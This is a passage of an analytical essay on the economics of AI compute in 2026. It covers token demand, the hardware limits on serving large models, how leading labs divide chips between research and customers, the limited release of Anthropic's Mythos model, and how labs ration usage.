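| Tokens, all providers (Epoch AI, from Exponential View) | Year to early 2026 | about 10 times |
| Tokens, all Google services (Pichai) | May 2025 to May 2026 | about 7 times |

Google's direct sales of tokens to developers and companies have grown even more slowly. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens per minute for the third quarter of 2025. A year later the figure was nearly 32 billion, about 4.6 times as many, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). It rose 40% in the latest quarter, which would be less than fourfold growth if sustained for a year.

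Supply growth is uneven. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, the chips it makes for Google, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. But sales of all AI chips have been growing 2.5 times a year, and if that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The May figures implied that tokens were growing three times as fast as chips. Tokens still seem to be growing faster, but probably not by that much.

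All the token counts can understate demand because they include only tokens that providers actually produced, and leave out customers who hit a usage cap and gave up. If a shortage of chips held back Google's sales in 2026, then its 4.6-fold growth in tokens understates the growth in demand. Token counts can grow faster than the stock of chips only because each token now takes less compute to produce or because providers have moved chips over from other work. Epoch AI adds that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing these tokens are. Ten times as many tokens from a small model may need no more compute than last year's tokens from a large one.

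For a lab with the best model, the demand that matters is demand for that model. Growth in Google's short search summaries doesn't show how many people would pay for the most capable system. But Pichai said that token use by Google's own developers rose from half a trillion a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. Customers want the best available model most often for coding, so demand for leading models may be growing faster than total token use.

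### Why a larger model may need newer racks

Labs don't publish the parameter counts of their closed models. Outside estimates put the largest models of 2026 at around ten trillion parameters, ten times as many as Kimi K2.6. These are guesses based mainly on how much compute the labs had for training, but they are good enough to show the problem.

At half a byte each, ten trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes. Before the 72-chip racks, the standard Nvidia machine was a server with eight H100 chips, which has 640 gigabytes of memory and can read about 27 terabytes per second. The model would need at least eight of these servers, and more to leave room for KV caches. The simplest way to divide it is to put the first layers on one server, the next layers on another, and so on. A token has to go through the layers in order, so the servers read their parts of the model one after another. For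 each token this takes

$$\frac{5 \text{ TB}}{27 \text{ TB/s}} \approx 185 \text{ milliseconds}$$

or about five tokens per second for each user. Adding servers doesn't help, because every token still has to wait for all 5 terabytes. In a GB200 rack, all 72 chips can read their share of each layer at the same time. The same 5 terabytes then take about 9 milliseconds, which allows up to 115 tokens per second.

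Engineers can partly get around this. DeepSeek, for example, served its V3 model on groups of 320 chips in 40 servers, with each layer spread over many chips so that they could all read at once. But the chips then have to exchange data for every layer, over links between servers that are several times slower than those inside a rack. A lab with older chips can probably still serve a very large model, but more slowly or at a higher cost per token.

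Memory also limits how many users fit on a rack. If the model needs a full byte per parameter to keep its quality, it takes up 10 of the 13.4 terabytes in a GB200 rack, which leaves 3.4 for KV caches. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves 10.7, enough for about three times as many users.

A leading lab may therefore have plenty of chips but too few that can serve its best model well. It can use the older chips for smaller models or research. But the gigawatts that companies announce include all their chips, so an outsider who divides a lab's total power by the energy its best model uses per token will overestimate how much of that model the lab can serve.

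### Getting more out of the same chips

Software can make up for some of the shortage. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. Each correct guess saves one reading of the main model's parameters, and running the small draft model takes very little compute.

With the best current methods, speculative decoding triples the speed of decode for a batch of a given size. It does not speed up prefill, so Epoch AI puts the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times. Checking several tokens at once also takes more arithmetic, so speculative decoding adds no output on a rack where arithmetic is already the bottleneck. It mainly allows a rack to reach its maximum output with fewer users. Most large providers probably use it already, and rivals can too, so it is unlikely to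 change which lab has the advantage.

Smaller models save much more. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, while OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells at close to cost. If both guesses are right, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce, and the 20 billion tokens per second in the earlier table would fall to about 5 billion for a model like GPT-5.5.

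Conversely, a provider can multiply its output by moving customers to a smaller model. Pichai said in May that large companies process about a trillion tokens a day, and could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work from other leading models to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which costs less than half as much. His estimate measures savings in money, not compute, and assumes that Flash, which Google sells, can do most of the work just as well.

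Epoch AI expects the compute crunch to raise prices for the largest models. Providers would reserve those models for work such as coding, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. These users might not notice a decline, because small models are improving quickly enough to match the previous year's best models.

### From tokens to value

To compare two labs, it is better to count completed tasks than tokens, and to multiply them by what they are worth:

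$$\text{value delivered} = \frac{\text{serving compute}}{\text{compute per task}} \times \text{value per task}$$

Lab A has 0.8 gigawatts for serving and needs 2 units of compute per task, so it can do 0.4 units of work. Lab B has 1.6 gigawatts and needs 1 unit per task, so it can do 1.6. Lab A delivers more value only if

$$\frac{\text{value of A's average task}}{\text{value of B's average task}} > \frac{1.6}{0.8} \times \frac{2}{1} = 4$$

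Half of this handicap comes from A having fewer chips, and half from its model needing more compute per task. Growth in the world's supply of chips doesn't change the threshold unless one lab's stock grows by a larger proportion than the other's. If both labs double their serving compute, A's tasks still have to be worth more than four times as much as the other lab's.

The threshold changes if Lab A can't use all its chips for its best model. Suppose half of its 0.8 gigawatts is in older servers that are too slow for that model. Lab A can then do only 0.2 units of work with the model, so those tasks have to be worth more than eight times as much as B's. Anything A earns from running a smaller model on the older servers lowers that multiple.

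Lab A could also serve a smaller model instead of its best one. If the smaller model matches Lab B's in quality and compute per task, Lab A can do 0.8 units of the same kind of work as Lab B. Its best model is then a good use of its chips only for tasks that become more than twice as valuable when that model does them. If tasks become three times as valuable on average, for example, Lab A delivers 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 with its best model and 0.8 with the smaller one. Lab A should therefore serve its best model, though Lab B still delivers more, at 1.6.

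The averages in the formula depend on how much valuable work there is to do. Lab A has so little capacity that it can use all of it for the most valuable tasks. Lab B does four times as many tasks, so it has to include less valuable ones, which lowers its average. If the work beyond the first 0.4 units is worth very little, Lab B's extra capacity hardly matters, and Lab A can win with a model that is only slightly better. If there is plenty of equally valuable work that both models can do, Lab A wins only if its model makes each task worth more than four times as much as Lab B's does.

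## Sorting uses by how much serving capacity they need

A model that is six months ahead will rarely make a routine office task worth four times as much. It is much more likely to do so when a single result is very valuable and only has to be produced once.

A proof is the clearest example. Once a model has found it, anyone can read it, and nobody has to pay for the calculation again. The same is true of a flaw in a widely used program, a way to break a cipher, or a better algorithm for training models. An analysis that informs one military decision is useful only once, but a headquarters makes few decisions of that importance. Coding is different, because a change to one company's billing system does nothing for the next company. The compute that a use requires is

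$$\text{compute needed} = n \times c$$

where n is the number of separate jobs and c is the compute for each. A theorem has n = 1, although c can be very large. For coding across an economy, c is modest but n runs to billions.

### What single results have cost

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years as a candidate for a US government standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find, develop and check a faster attack, for roughly $100,000 at customer prices. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised on project management. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>,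 a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extended well-known tools that any specialist could have picked up, and that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. For about the same price, Mythos Preview also used a billion output tokens to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

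OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was much larger. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the effort used about 10,000 agents working at once, took 88 hours and produced 130 billion output tokens. That is about 410,000 tokens per second, or 0.3% of Google's estimated output.

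OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that price, though the internal model may cost more to run.

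These amounts translate roughly into numbers of chips. If a recent Nvidia chip costs $3.50 an hour to rent and draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, then $100,000 pays for about 29,000 chip-hours, or 480 chips for 60 hours. The real number is lower if the $100,000 includes a profit. Lab A's 0.8 gigawatts would power 400,000 such chips.

| Use | Price | Time | Chips, at most | Share of Lab A's serving compute |
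|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | $100,000 | 60 hours | 480 | 0.1% |
| Attack on weakened AES | $100,000 | about a week | 170 | 0.04% |
| Navier–Stokes | $6.5 million | 88 hours | 21,000 | 5% |
| 100 coding agents for a team of three | $300,000 a month | continuous | 120 | 0.03% |

The last row comes from Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer whose team ran 100 coding agents for a month. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports the bill in its title and adds that it would have been about $300,000 without a faster, more expensive mode. The team's share of Lab A's chips is the smallest in the table, but other programmers would want the same, and Lab A could serve only 10,000 of them at that level of use. Steinberger is an extreme case, and OpenAI covers the cost. Still, if the ordinary programmer needs a hundredth as much, Lab A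 can serve only one million of the world's 30 million software engineers.

Coding is also only part of the demand. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said in May 2026 that people now use AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in roughly half of all US jobs, as Lichtenberg reported in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time* (2026). At the same event, the head of the insurer AIG said that Claude was 88% as accurate as a human expert on insurance claims. An insurer handles many claims, and a slightly better model improves each one only a little, so Lab B's extra capacity counts most in this kind of work.

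A single result can take a lot of serving compute. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents found a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had started on all the open Millennium Prize problems at once, but even a lab of its size had to choose, and after the Euler result it moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. A lab with a tenth of Lab A's chips would have needed half its serving compute for nearly four days to do the Navier–Stokes work.

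Could Lab B make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it? If each attempt at a problem has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts. Lab B can make four times as many attempts as Lab A. It keeps up, then, as long as its model is at least a quarter as likely to succeed each time. Anthropic's results with the Firefox browser suggest that the gap between models can be much bigger than that. In Lichtenberg's *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (2026), Amodei said that an earlier model had found roughly 20 flaws in Firefox and that Mythos, three months later, found almost 300. Amodei did not say how much computing went into each search, so the fifteenfold difference may partly reflect more effort. But copies of one model also tend to fail in the same places,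 which makes extra attempts worth less than the formula implies.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The public learned about Mythos on March 26, 2026, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement of the model in an unsecured online store with close to 3,000 other files. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos far ahead of any other model at hacking and planned to give defenders early access so they could fix their software first. Anthropic also called the model "very expensive for us to serve", according to *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026), and promised to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

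Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited it to members of Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia among the first members. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus, Anthropic's best model on general sale. Anthropic also set aside $100 million in usage credits for defenders, according to SoftwareReviews' *Anthropic's "The Briefing"*.

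The company gave security as its reason for the restriction, but critics who had read the leaked draft suspected that the real reason was a lack of chips. The timing supported their suspicion, since Axios (2026) had reported five days before the announcement that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which sells a competing product, called the restriction "fear-based marketing", according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman compares Anthropic's Mythos to dropping a bomb*.

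The US government worried about compute too. In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organizations access to Mythos. About 50, including the National Security Agency, already had it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that officials including David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. They feared that new users would slow the model down for the government, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

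Amodei has said that Mythos used a tiny fraction of Anthropic's compute, which is very likely true. If Glasswing's members had spent all $100 million of their credits in six months, by the earlier arithmetic they would have kept at most 6,500 chips busy, drawing about 1% of the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI guessed Anthropic had in 2025. But a model that only 50 organizations can use will always take a small share of a large company's chips, and the critics were asking what would have happened if everyone could use it.

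If half of Anthropic's traffic had moved from Opus to Mythos, and each task took five times the compute, the company would have needed three times its serving capacity, which it clearly did not have in April. The price per token may overstate the extra capacity needed, though. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview did slightly better than Opus 4.6 with about a fifth of the tokens, so the cost per task was nearly the same. Users might have used the savings for longer and harder jobs, as programmers often do, and the shortage would have returned.

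Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general sale, came out two months after the Mythos announcement. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8 but 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn said the company was releasing the model because it had more confidence in its safeguards, which pass risky requests to Opus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). At least 95% of sessions never triggered these safeguards.

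Both sides can cite this release. The lower price fits the leaked plan to make the model cheaper to run first, although Anthropic may also have accepted a smaller margin. The safeguards were new as well, so the release date alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic had been waiting for them or for lower running costs. A better test is Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic sold at the same price but only to vetted partners. A chip shortage cannot explain why Anthropic would sell one version to everybody and restrict another that costs the same to serve. Anthropic has kept this division since then. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version costs only $8 and $40 but is still available only to vetted organizations.

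The security motive was real and probably enough on its own to keep Mythos Preview off the market. The leaked draft is also good evidence that Anthropic could not have served it widely in April at a price close to Opus's. The White House's fear about 70 more users looks exaggerated, since Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 new organizations before Mythos 5 came out.

Amodei also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. Anthropic still got much of the benefit of a lead in the first kind of work. Using a small part of its chips, its partners found thousands of flaws and its own researchers found the attacks on HAWK and AES. Its advantage over OpenAI did not last long. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement and, Lichtenberg notes, did almost as well in the British government's test of a complete cyberattack.

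### When results need follow-through

Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody fixes it. In May, Amodei said that Anthropic and its partners had identified tens of thousands of flaws and that "only a small fraction have been fixed". JPMorgan, which received Mythos in April, had hundreds of employees working full time on its systems a month later, according to Quartz (2026). If uses that need few copies of a model also need large numbers of people to do the follow-up work, a lead of a few months may end before it brings an advantage.

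For defense, this objection is largely right. Amodei guessed that other American labs were one to three months behind and Chinese ones perhaps six to twelve. The Next Web (2026) described the six to twelve months as the window for patching. To fix 20,000 flaws in six months, software makers would have to repair about 110 a day, and their customers would then have to install every update. Some of the flaws were decades old, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system, so the people who know the code may no longer be available.

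More chips would help with only part of defending software. A model can write and test patches, but the compute needed then grows with the number of programs that need repair, much as it does in ordinary coding work. Each bank also has its own internal software to search. An attacker needs much less compute, since one flaw that the defenders have missed may be enough. A rival that reaches the same capability with few chips can therefore be dangerous long before it can protect its own country's software.

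The objection is weaker for results that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The HAWK attack came with code that recovers a key from a deliberately weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, and nobody had to replace any software because HAWK was not in use. The attack on AES was harder to confirm because it is far too slow to run. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it was correct. Anthropic expects this kind of checking to become the bottleneck in academic cryptography, as it already is in software security.

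Follow-through also matters less when whoever finishes first gets most of the reward, and a one-week lead can then be worth as much as a one-year lead. OpenAI, for example, began its effort after hearing rumors that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumors concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who turned out to have solved a version of the Euler problem.

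### Use inside the lab

A lab can also use its best model for its own research. This is deployment even though no customer sees it and it produces no revenue at first. OpenAI's model for Navier–Stokes was still in training when it found the proof. In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that Anthropic uses Claude to speed up its own development.

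Internal use includes both kinds of work. In May 2026, Google's own developers were using three trillion tokens a day, about 3% of the company's total, presumably mostly for everyday coding. But a lab has to find a new training method only once, like a theorem, and can then use it in every later model.

Such work compounds the lead only if it speeds the leader up by more than it speeds up the follower, which has its own AI. Let r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> be the months of progress, at the old pace, that each lab now makes in a month, and let d be what Lab B gains each month by copying. Lab A's lead then changes by

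$$r_A - r_B - d$$

months of progress per month. Suppose that AI makes Lab A's research 30% faster and Lab B's 20% faster, and that copying gives B another 0.2. A's lead shrinks by 0.1 each month, even though A has the better model and is moving faster than ever. For the lead to compound, the difference between r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> has to exceed d and keep growing as the lead does. This is most likely when a new model can do research that the previous one could not do at all, and when the lab keeps its methods secret.

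Experiments are the main obstacle. At Steinberger's cheaper rate, a coding agent costs about $36,000 a year. If the agent does AI research and needs just 100 chips to test its ideas, those chips cost about $3 million a year. The agent is not much use without them, and Lab B has twice as many research chips as Lab A. To make up for having fewer chips, a better model would have to choose much better experiments.

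Lab A has more to gain from research that makes its models cheaper to serve. Suppose it takes 5% of its serving compute away from customers, about as much as the Navier–Stokes effort would need, and uses it to look for savings. If it finds a way to cut the compute per task by 10%, the remaining 95% of its chips can do

$$\frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06$$

times as many tasks as before. After that it can return the 5% to customers and do 11% more. Lab B can make the same saving as soon as it learns the method, and with twice the chips it would gain more from it.

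## How leading labs divide compute between research and customers

Lab A has 2 gigawatts of chips and uses 0.8 gigawatts to serve customers. When it has to turn customers away, it could stop some experiments and use those chips to serve them instead. Its shortage of serving capacity is therefore partly a choice, because it has decided that its next model is worth more than the customers it is turning away now.

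### When to move a chip

A lab gets the most value from its chips when the last chip it assigns to customers is worth as much as the last chip it assigns to research. If the last serving chip brings in $4 an hour and the last research chip is worth $3, the lab gains about $1 an hour by moving a chip from research to serving. Each move narrows the gap, because a lab serves its best-paying customers and runs its most promising experiments first.

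With a simple assumption, an outsider can work backward from a lab's split to what the lab must believe. Suppose that each doubling of serving compute S adds the same value v, and each doubling of research compute R adds the same value w. The last chips are then equally valuable when

$$\frac{v}{S} = \frac{w}{R} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{S}{S+R} = \frac{v}{v+w}$$

A lab that uses 60% of its compute for research and 40% to serve customers is acting as if doubling its research compute were worth 1.5 times as much as doubling its serving compute. The best split depends only on v and w, not on how many chips the lab has, so a lab that triples its chips will still keep 60% for research and may still turn customers away. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reported that OpenAI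 still set new daily limits for Plus subscribers that spring.

Ben Thompson argued in April 2026, in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, that AI companies are now limited by opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of their compute. The electricity for one more answer is cheap compared with the chips, so anyone who has chips will run them all the time and has to decide which work to run on them.

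Thompson's example was Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, had grown less than investors expected. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said Microsoft gave its new chips first to its own Copilot products, then to research, and last to Azure's customers. If Azure had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters, Hood said, its growth would have been over 40%. Microsoft preferred its own products because they have higher margins and keep customers longer.

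Thompson also thought that ChatGPT's popularity had become a burden for OpenAI, because free chats use chips that could be doing paid work for businesses. OpenAI hopes that advertising will eventually pay for those chats. Thompson argued that Meta, by contrast, could serve consumers with no opportunity cost because it had no cloud or business customers to turn away. That argument no longer held by August, when Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Meta could use its chips itself or rent them to Anthropic or OpenAI at very high margins. Using those chips to serve consumers would therefore mean giving up rental income.

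### Why research is hard to value

A lab knows within a month what its serving chips have earned. Research chips earn their return later, through a model whose value depends on what rivals have released by then. The lab also can't easily trace that value to particular chips, because most research compute goes to experiments, many of which fail.

Dylan Patel puts a leading lab's compute at 50% for research, 10% for development and 40% for serving. Research means trying out new designs, training data mixtures and settings, while development means training the model the lab will release. Patel said the main training run for Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, which would be at most 10–14% of the 1.4 to 2 gigawatts Anthropic probably had at the time. Epoch AI found a similar pattern at OpenAI and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, where final training runs used a minority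 of research and development compute.

If a lab moved a thousand chips from experiments to serving customers, its next model might be no worse, because the canceled experiments would probably have produced nothing useful. But one of them might have produced a method that made every later model cheaper to train. A lab that cuts research gradually may not notice the loss until a rival releases a better model.

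Lab A's choice shows how much depends on this. If it raises the share of its compute for serving from 40% to 60%, it has 1.2 gigawatts for customers. Its average task then has to be worth more than

$$\frac{1.6}{1.2} \times \frac{2}{1} \approx 2.7$$

times as much as Lab B's, instead of four times. That could change which lab comes out ahead. If Lab A's tasks are worth three times as much as B's, it used to deliver 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 against B's 1.6. Now it delivers 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Over the six months of its lead, Lab A does as much extra work as it would have done in three months at the old split.

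In exchange, its research compute falls from 1.2 to 0.8 gigawatts. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to research compute raised to some power α. A new model that Lab A would have finished in six months now takes

$$6 \times \left(\frac{1.2}{0.8}\right)^{\alpha} \text{ months}$$

| α | Time to next model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 7.3 months | 6 weeks |
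| 0.2 | 6.5 months | 2 weeks |

Lab B catches up with the current model after six months, so Lab A has no lead during the delay. A two-week delay is worth accepting for 50% more work, but a three-month delay probably isn't, particularly if customers leave and don't come back. α is very uncertain and probably changes as the lab's bottleneck shifts between chips, people and ideas.

If Lab B responds by also moving to 60%, the threshold goes back up to four, and both labs have slowed their research. Even if Lab A stopped all research and used all 2 gigawatts to serve customers while Lab B kept the old split, Lab A's tasks would still have to be worth 1.6 times as much as Lab B's.

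Some labs may value compute for research at more than any customer could pay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, summed up the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this will serve customers mainly to pay for research. Dylan Patel said nearly the same of both Anthropic and OpenAI. But companies have legal reasons to describe every danger in a prospectus as strongly as they can, so Anthropic's warning about rivals is weaker evidence than how it spends its money.

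Investors may disagree with a lab about how to divide its compute between research and customers. Dwarkesh Patel asked what shareholders would do if a public company turned down $200 billion of revenue in order to train more. Anthropic's shareholders could do little, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure in which a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board.

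### What Anthropic spent on serving

Until Anthropic filed its IPO prospectus on October 26, 2026, outsiders had to rely on leaks. Epoch AI, for example, based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on press reports of the company's own "optimistic" projections. The prospectus puts compute and infrastructure expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that expense went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

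A third of the bill is just under $3 billion, so each dollar Anthropic spent on serving brought in more than $5. Dylan Patel gave nearly the same ratio, at best $50 of revenue for $10 of serving compute. At the same rate, the other $6 billion of compute, which went to research, would have brought in over $30 billion, twice the company's actual revenue. Anthropic would have earned less than that, because it would have had to cut its prices to find so many more customers. But it was turning some customers away in those months, so a fair amount of the extra capacity would have sold at full price.

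Less than a third is lower than Dylan Patel's 40%, though the two figures may measure different things. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude for their own cloud customers, and Patel counts those chips as Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including them would raise Anthropic's total by about a quarter. If the $8.9 billion leaves them out, and Anthropic served customers with 25–33% of its own compute, then the share for serving becomes

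$$\frac{0.25 + 0.25}{1.25} = 40\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{0.33 + 0.25}{1.25} \approx 47\%$$

That range includes both Patel's figure and Epoch AI's estimate of 44% for OpenAI. All of these numbers are rough, and Patel gave his in conversation, but they all strongly suggest that research takes about half or more of a leading lab's compute.

The share of spending that goes to serving also differs from the share of chips, because labs pay very different prices for different compute. Suppose a lab spends a third of its compute budget on serving. Customers get only 20% of its compute if serving compute costs twice as much per unit as research compute, but 50% if research compute costs twice as much. A lab may well serve customers on its newest, most expensive hardware, since older machines run large models too slowly, and its spending would then overstate the customers' share of the chips.

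What counts as research can also be unclear in the accounts. Much of modern training consists of running a model on problems and adjusting it based on the results. Dylan Patel expects most compute to go to this kind of work. A chip used all day to generate answers may therefore be supporting research, and so may one used to answer questions from the lab's own engineers.

### Are labs moving compute away from customers?

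Most people in the industry expect serving to take a growing share of compute as more people use AI. Dylan Patel expects that share to shrink, and said in August that it had already been shrinking for about three months. He reasoned that Anthropic was adding more compute nearly every month, while its revenue was no longer growing by larger and larger amounts. He called it "self-evident" that the new chips were therefore going mostly to research.

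This inference is weak because revenue can slow for other reasons. A lab can cut its prices, customers can switch to cheaper models, or a rival can release something better. Anthropic's third-quarter results, published after Patel spoke, show how hard it is to tell these causes apart. The table uses figures from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, and from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

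| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic may have moved chips to research between the second and third quarters, but its compute spending and revenue are not good evidence that it did. Spending on compute rose by 78% and revenue by 47%, but about $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute at higher prices. If that compute cost twice the normal rate, it would have cost $2.5 billion on ordinary terms, and Anthropic's total compute grew by a third, less than its revenue. If $1 billion of the second-quarter bill was also for compute at double the price, total compute grew by 46%, almost exactly as much as revenue.

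Patel's prediction also seems to conflict with the rule for dividing chips, which gives customers more chips if each serving chip earns more and the value of research stays the same. But the value of research rises too, because a better model will earn money on the chips that the lab has next year. A lab that expects to have three times as many chips will gain three times as much from the same improvement. In the formula, both v and w rise, and the research share grows only if w rises faster. This seems plausible for a lab that is growing quickly, but some of the reason to favor research will disappear when its growth in chips slows.

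A young lab also needs revenue to pay for its chips, so it may have to serve more customers than it would like. If each serving chip earns twice as much, half as many chips can cover the same bill, and the lab can use the rest for research. Patel thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have reached this point. If so, a lab with a capability lead may keep more of its compute for research as it succeeds, and its customers would see a shortage even while its total number of chips was growing fast.

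### How labs ration

A lab that is short of serving compute can raise its prices, and labs have done so to some extent. OpenAI, for instance, introduced a $100 monthly plan in April 2026. But many customers pay a flat fee, and a lab that wants people to build their work around its product will hesitate to make it much more expensive. So labs also ration usage, in ways that range from almost invisible to obvious.

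The least visible way to ration compute is to give customers a smaller model, or to have the same model think for less time or write less. In late 2024, Claude sometimes switched to "concise" answers when demand was high. In April 2026, as Thompson noted, many users complained that Claude had become less intelligent over the previous month. These complaints are hard to check because customers can't see what the lab is running. A lab that rations this way also loses some of its capability lead, since customers judge it by the answers they get rather than by its best model's score.

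In the spring of 2026, Anthropic began metering use during busy hours, from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew. Many of the chips a provider needs at its busiest hour aren't needed to serve customers at night, so moving some work to the evening lets the same chips serve more people. Anthropic also schedules training around the peak, a source told Axios.

Those peak hours make up only 30 of the 168 hours in a week. Lab A could serve customers with 60% of its compute during the peak and about 36% the rest of the time, and still average 40%. This scheduling would raise its peak serving capacity by half without reducing its total research compute over the week. Pausing a large training run wastes some time, so a lab would probably pause small experiments first.

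Usage caps cut people off once they reach a limit. Google restricted free access to Gemini 3 after demand for it surged in November 2025. Some of Anthropic's heaviest users reported reaching a limit after only a few prompts, and they rearranged their working days around when their allowances reset. Caps are a poor way to sort tasks by value because they stop urgent work as readily as casual use. Anthropic softens this by selling extra use to subscribers who have reached their limit, so they face a higher price instead of a cutoff.

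Labs can also withdraw a whole product. OpenAI closed its Sora video model in the spring of 2026, partly to free up compute. This follows the rule from the start of the section that a lab in need of chips should take them from whatever use earns the least. Closing Sora was harder on its users than a cap would have been, but it affected no one else, and the chips remain available for other uses.

OpenAI had already withdrawn a model for similar reasons a year earlier. GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, was its largest model at the time and cost $150 per million output tokens, 15 times as much as GPT-4o. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", so only subscribers to its $200 monthly plan got the model at first. In April OpenAI announced that developers would lose access in July, less than five months after the model's release, because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did about as well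 on many tasks.

Outages are the most visible form of rationing, and the only form that labs don't choose. They also do the most damage, because a business that has built a process around a model can plan for a quota but not for a few hours without service.

### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI and far more demand than it had planned for. It used almost all the methods above, while OpenAI promised its customers higher limits. If serving capacity decides who wins customers, Anthropic should have lost sales.

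Sales grew faster than ever. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the figures up to May, and the later ones are Sacra's estimates. All are run rates, which scale recent sales to a full year, so a run rate of $30 billion means about $2.5 billion a month.

| Date | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
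| March | $19 billion |
| April | $30 billion |
| Late May | over $47 billion |
| July | $65 billion |
| October | $80 billion |

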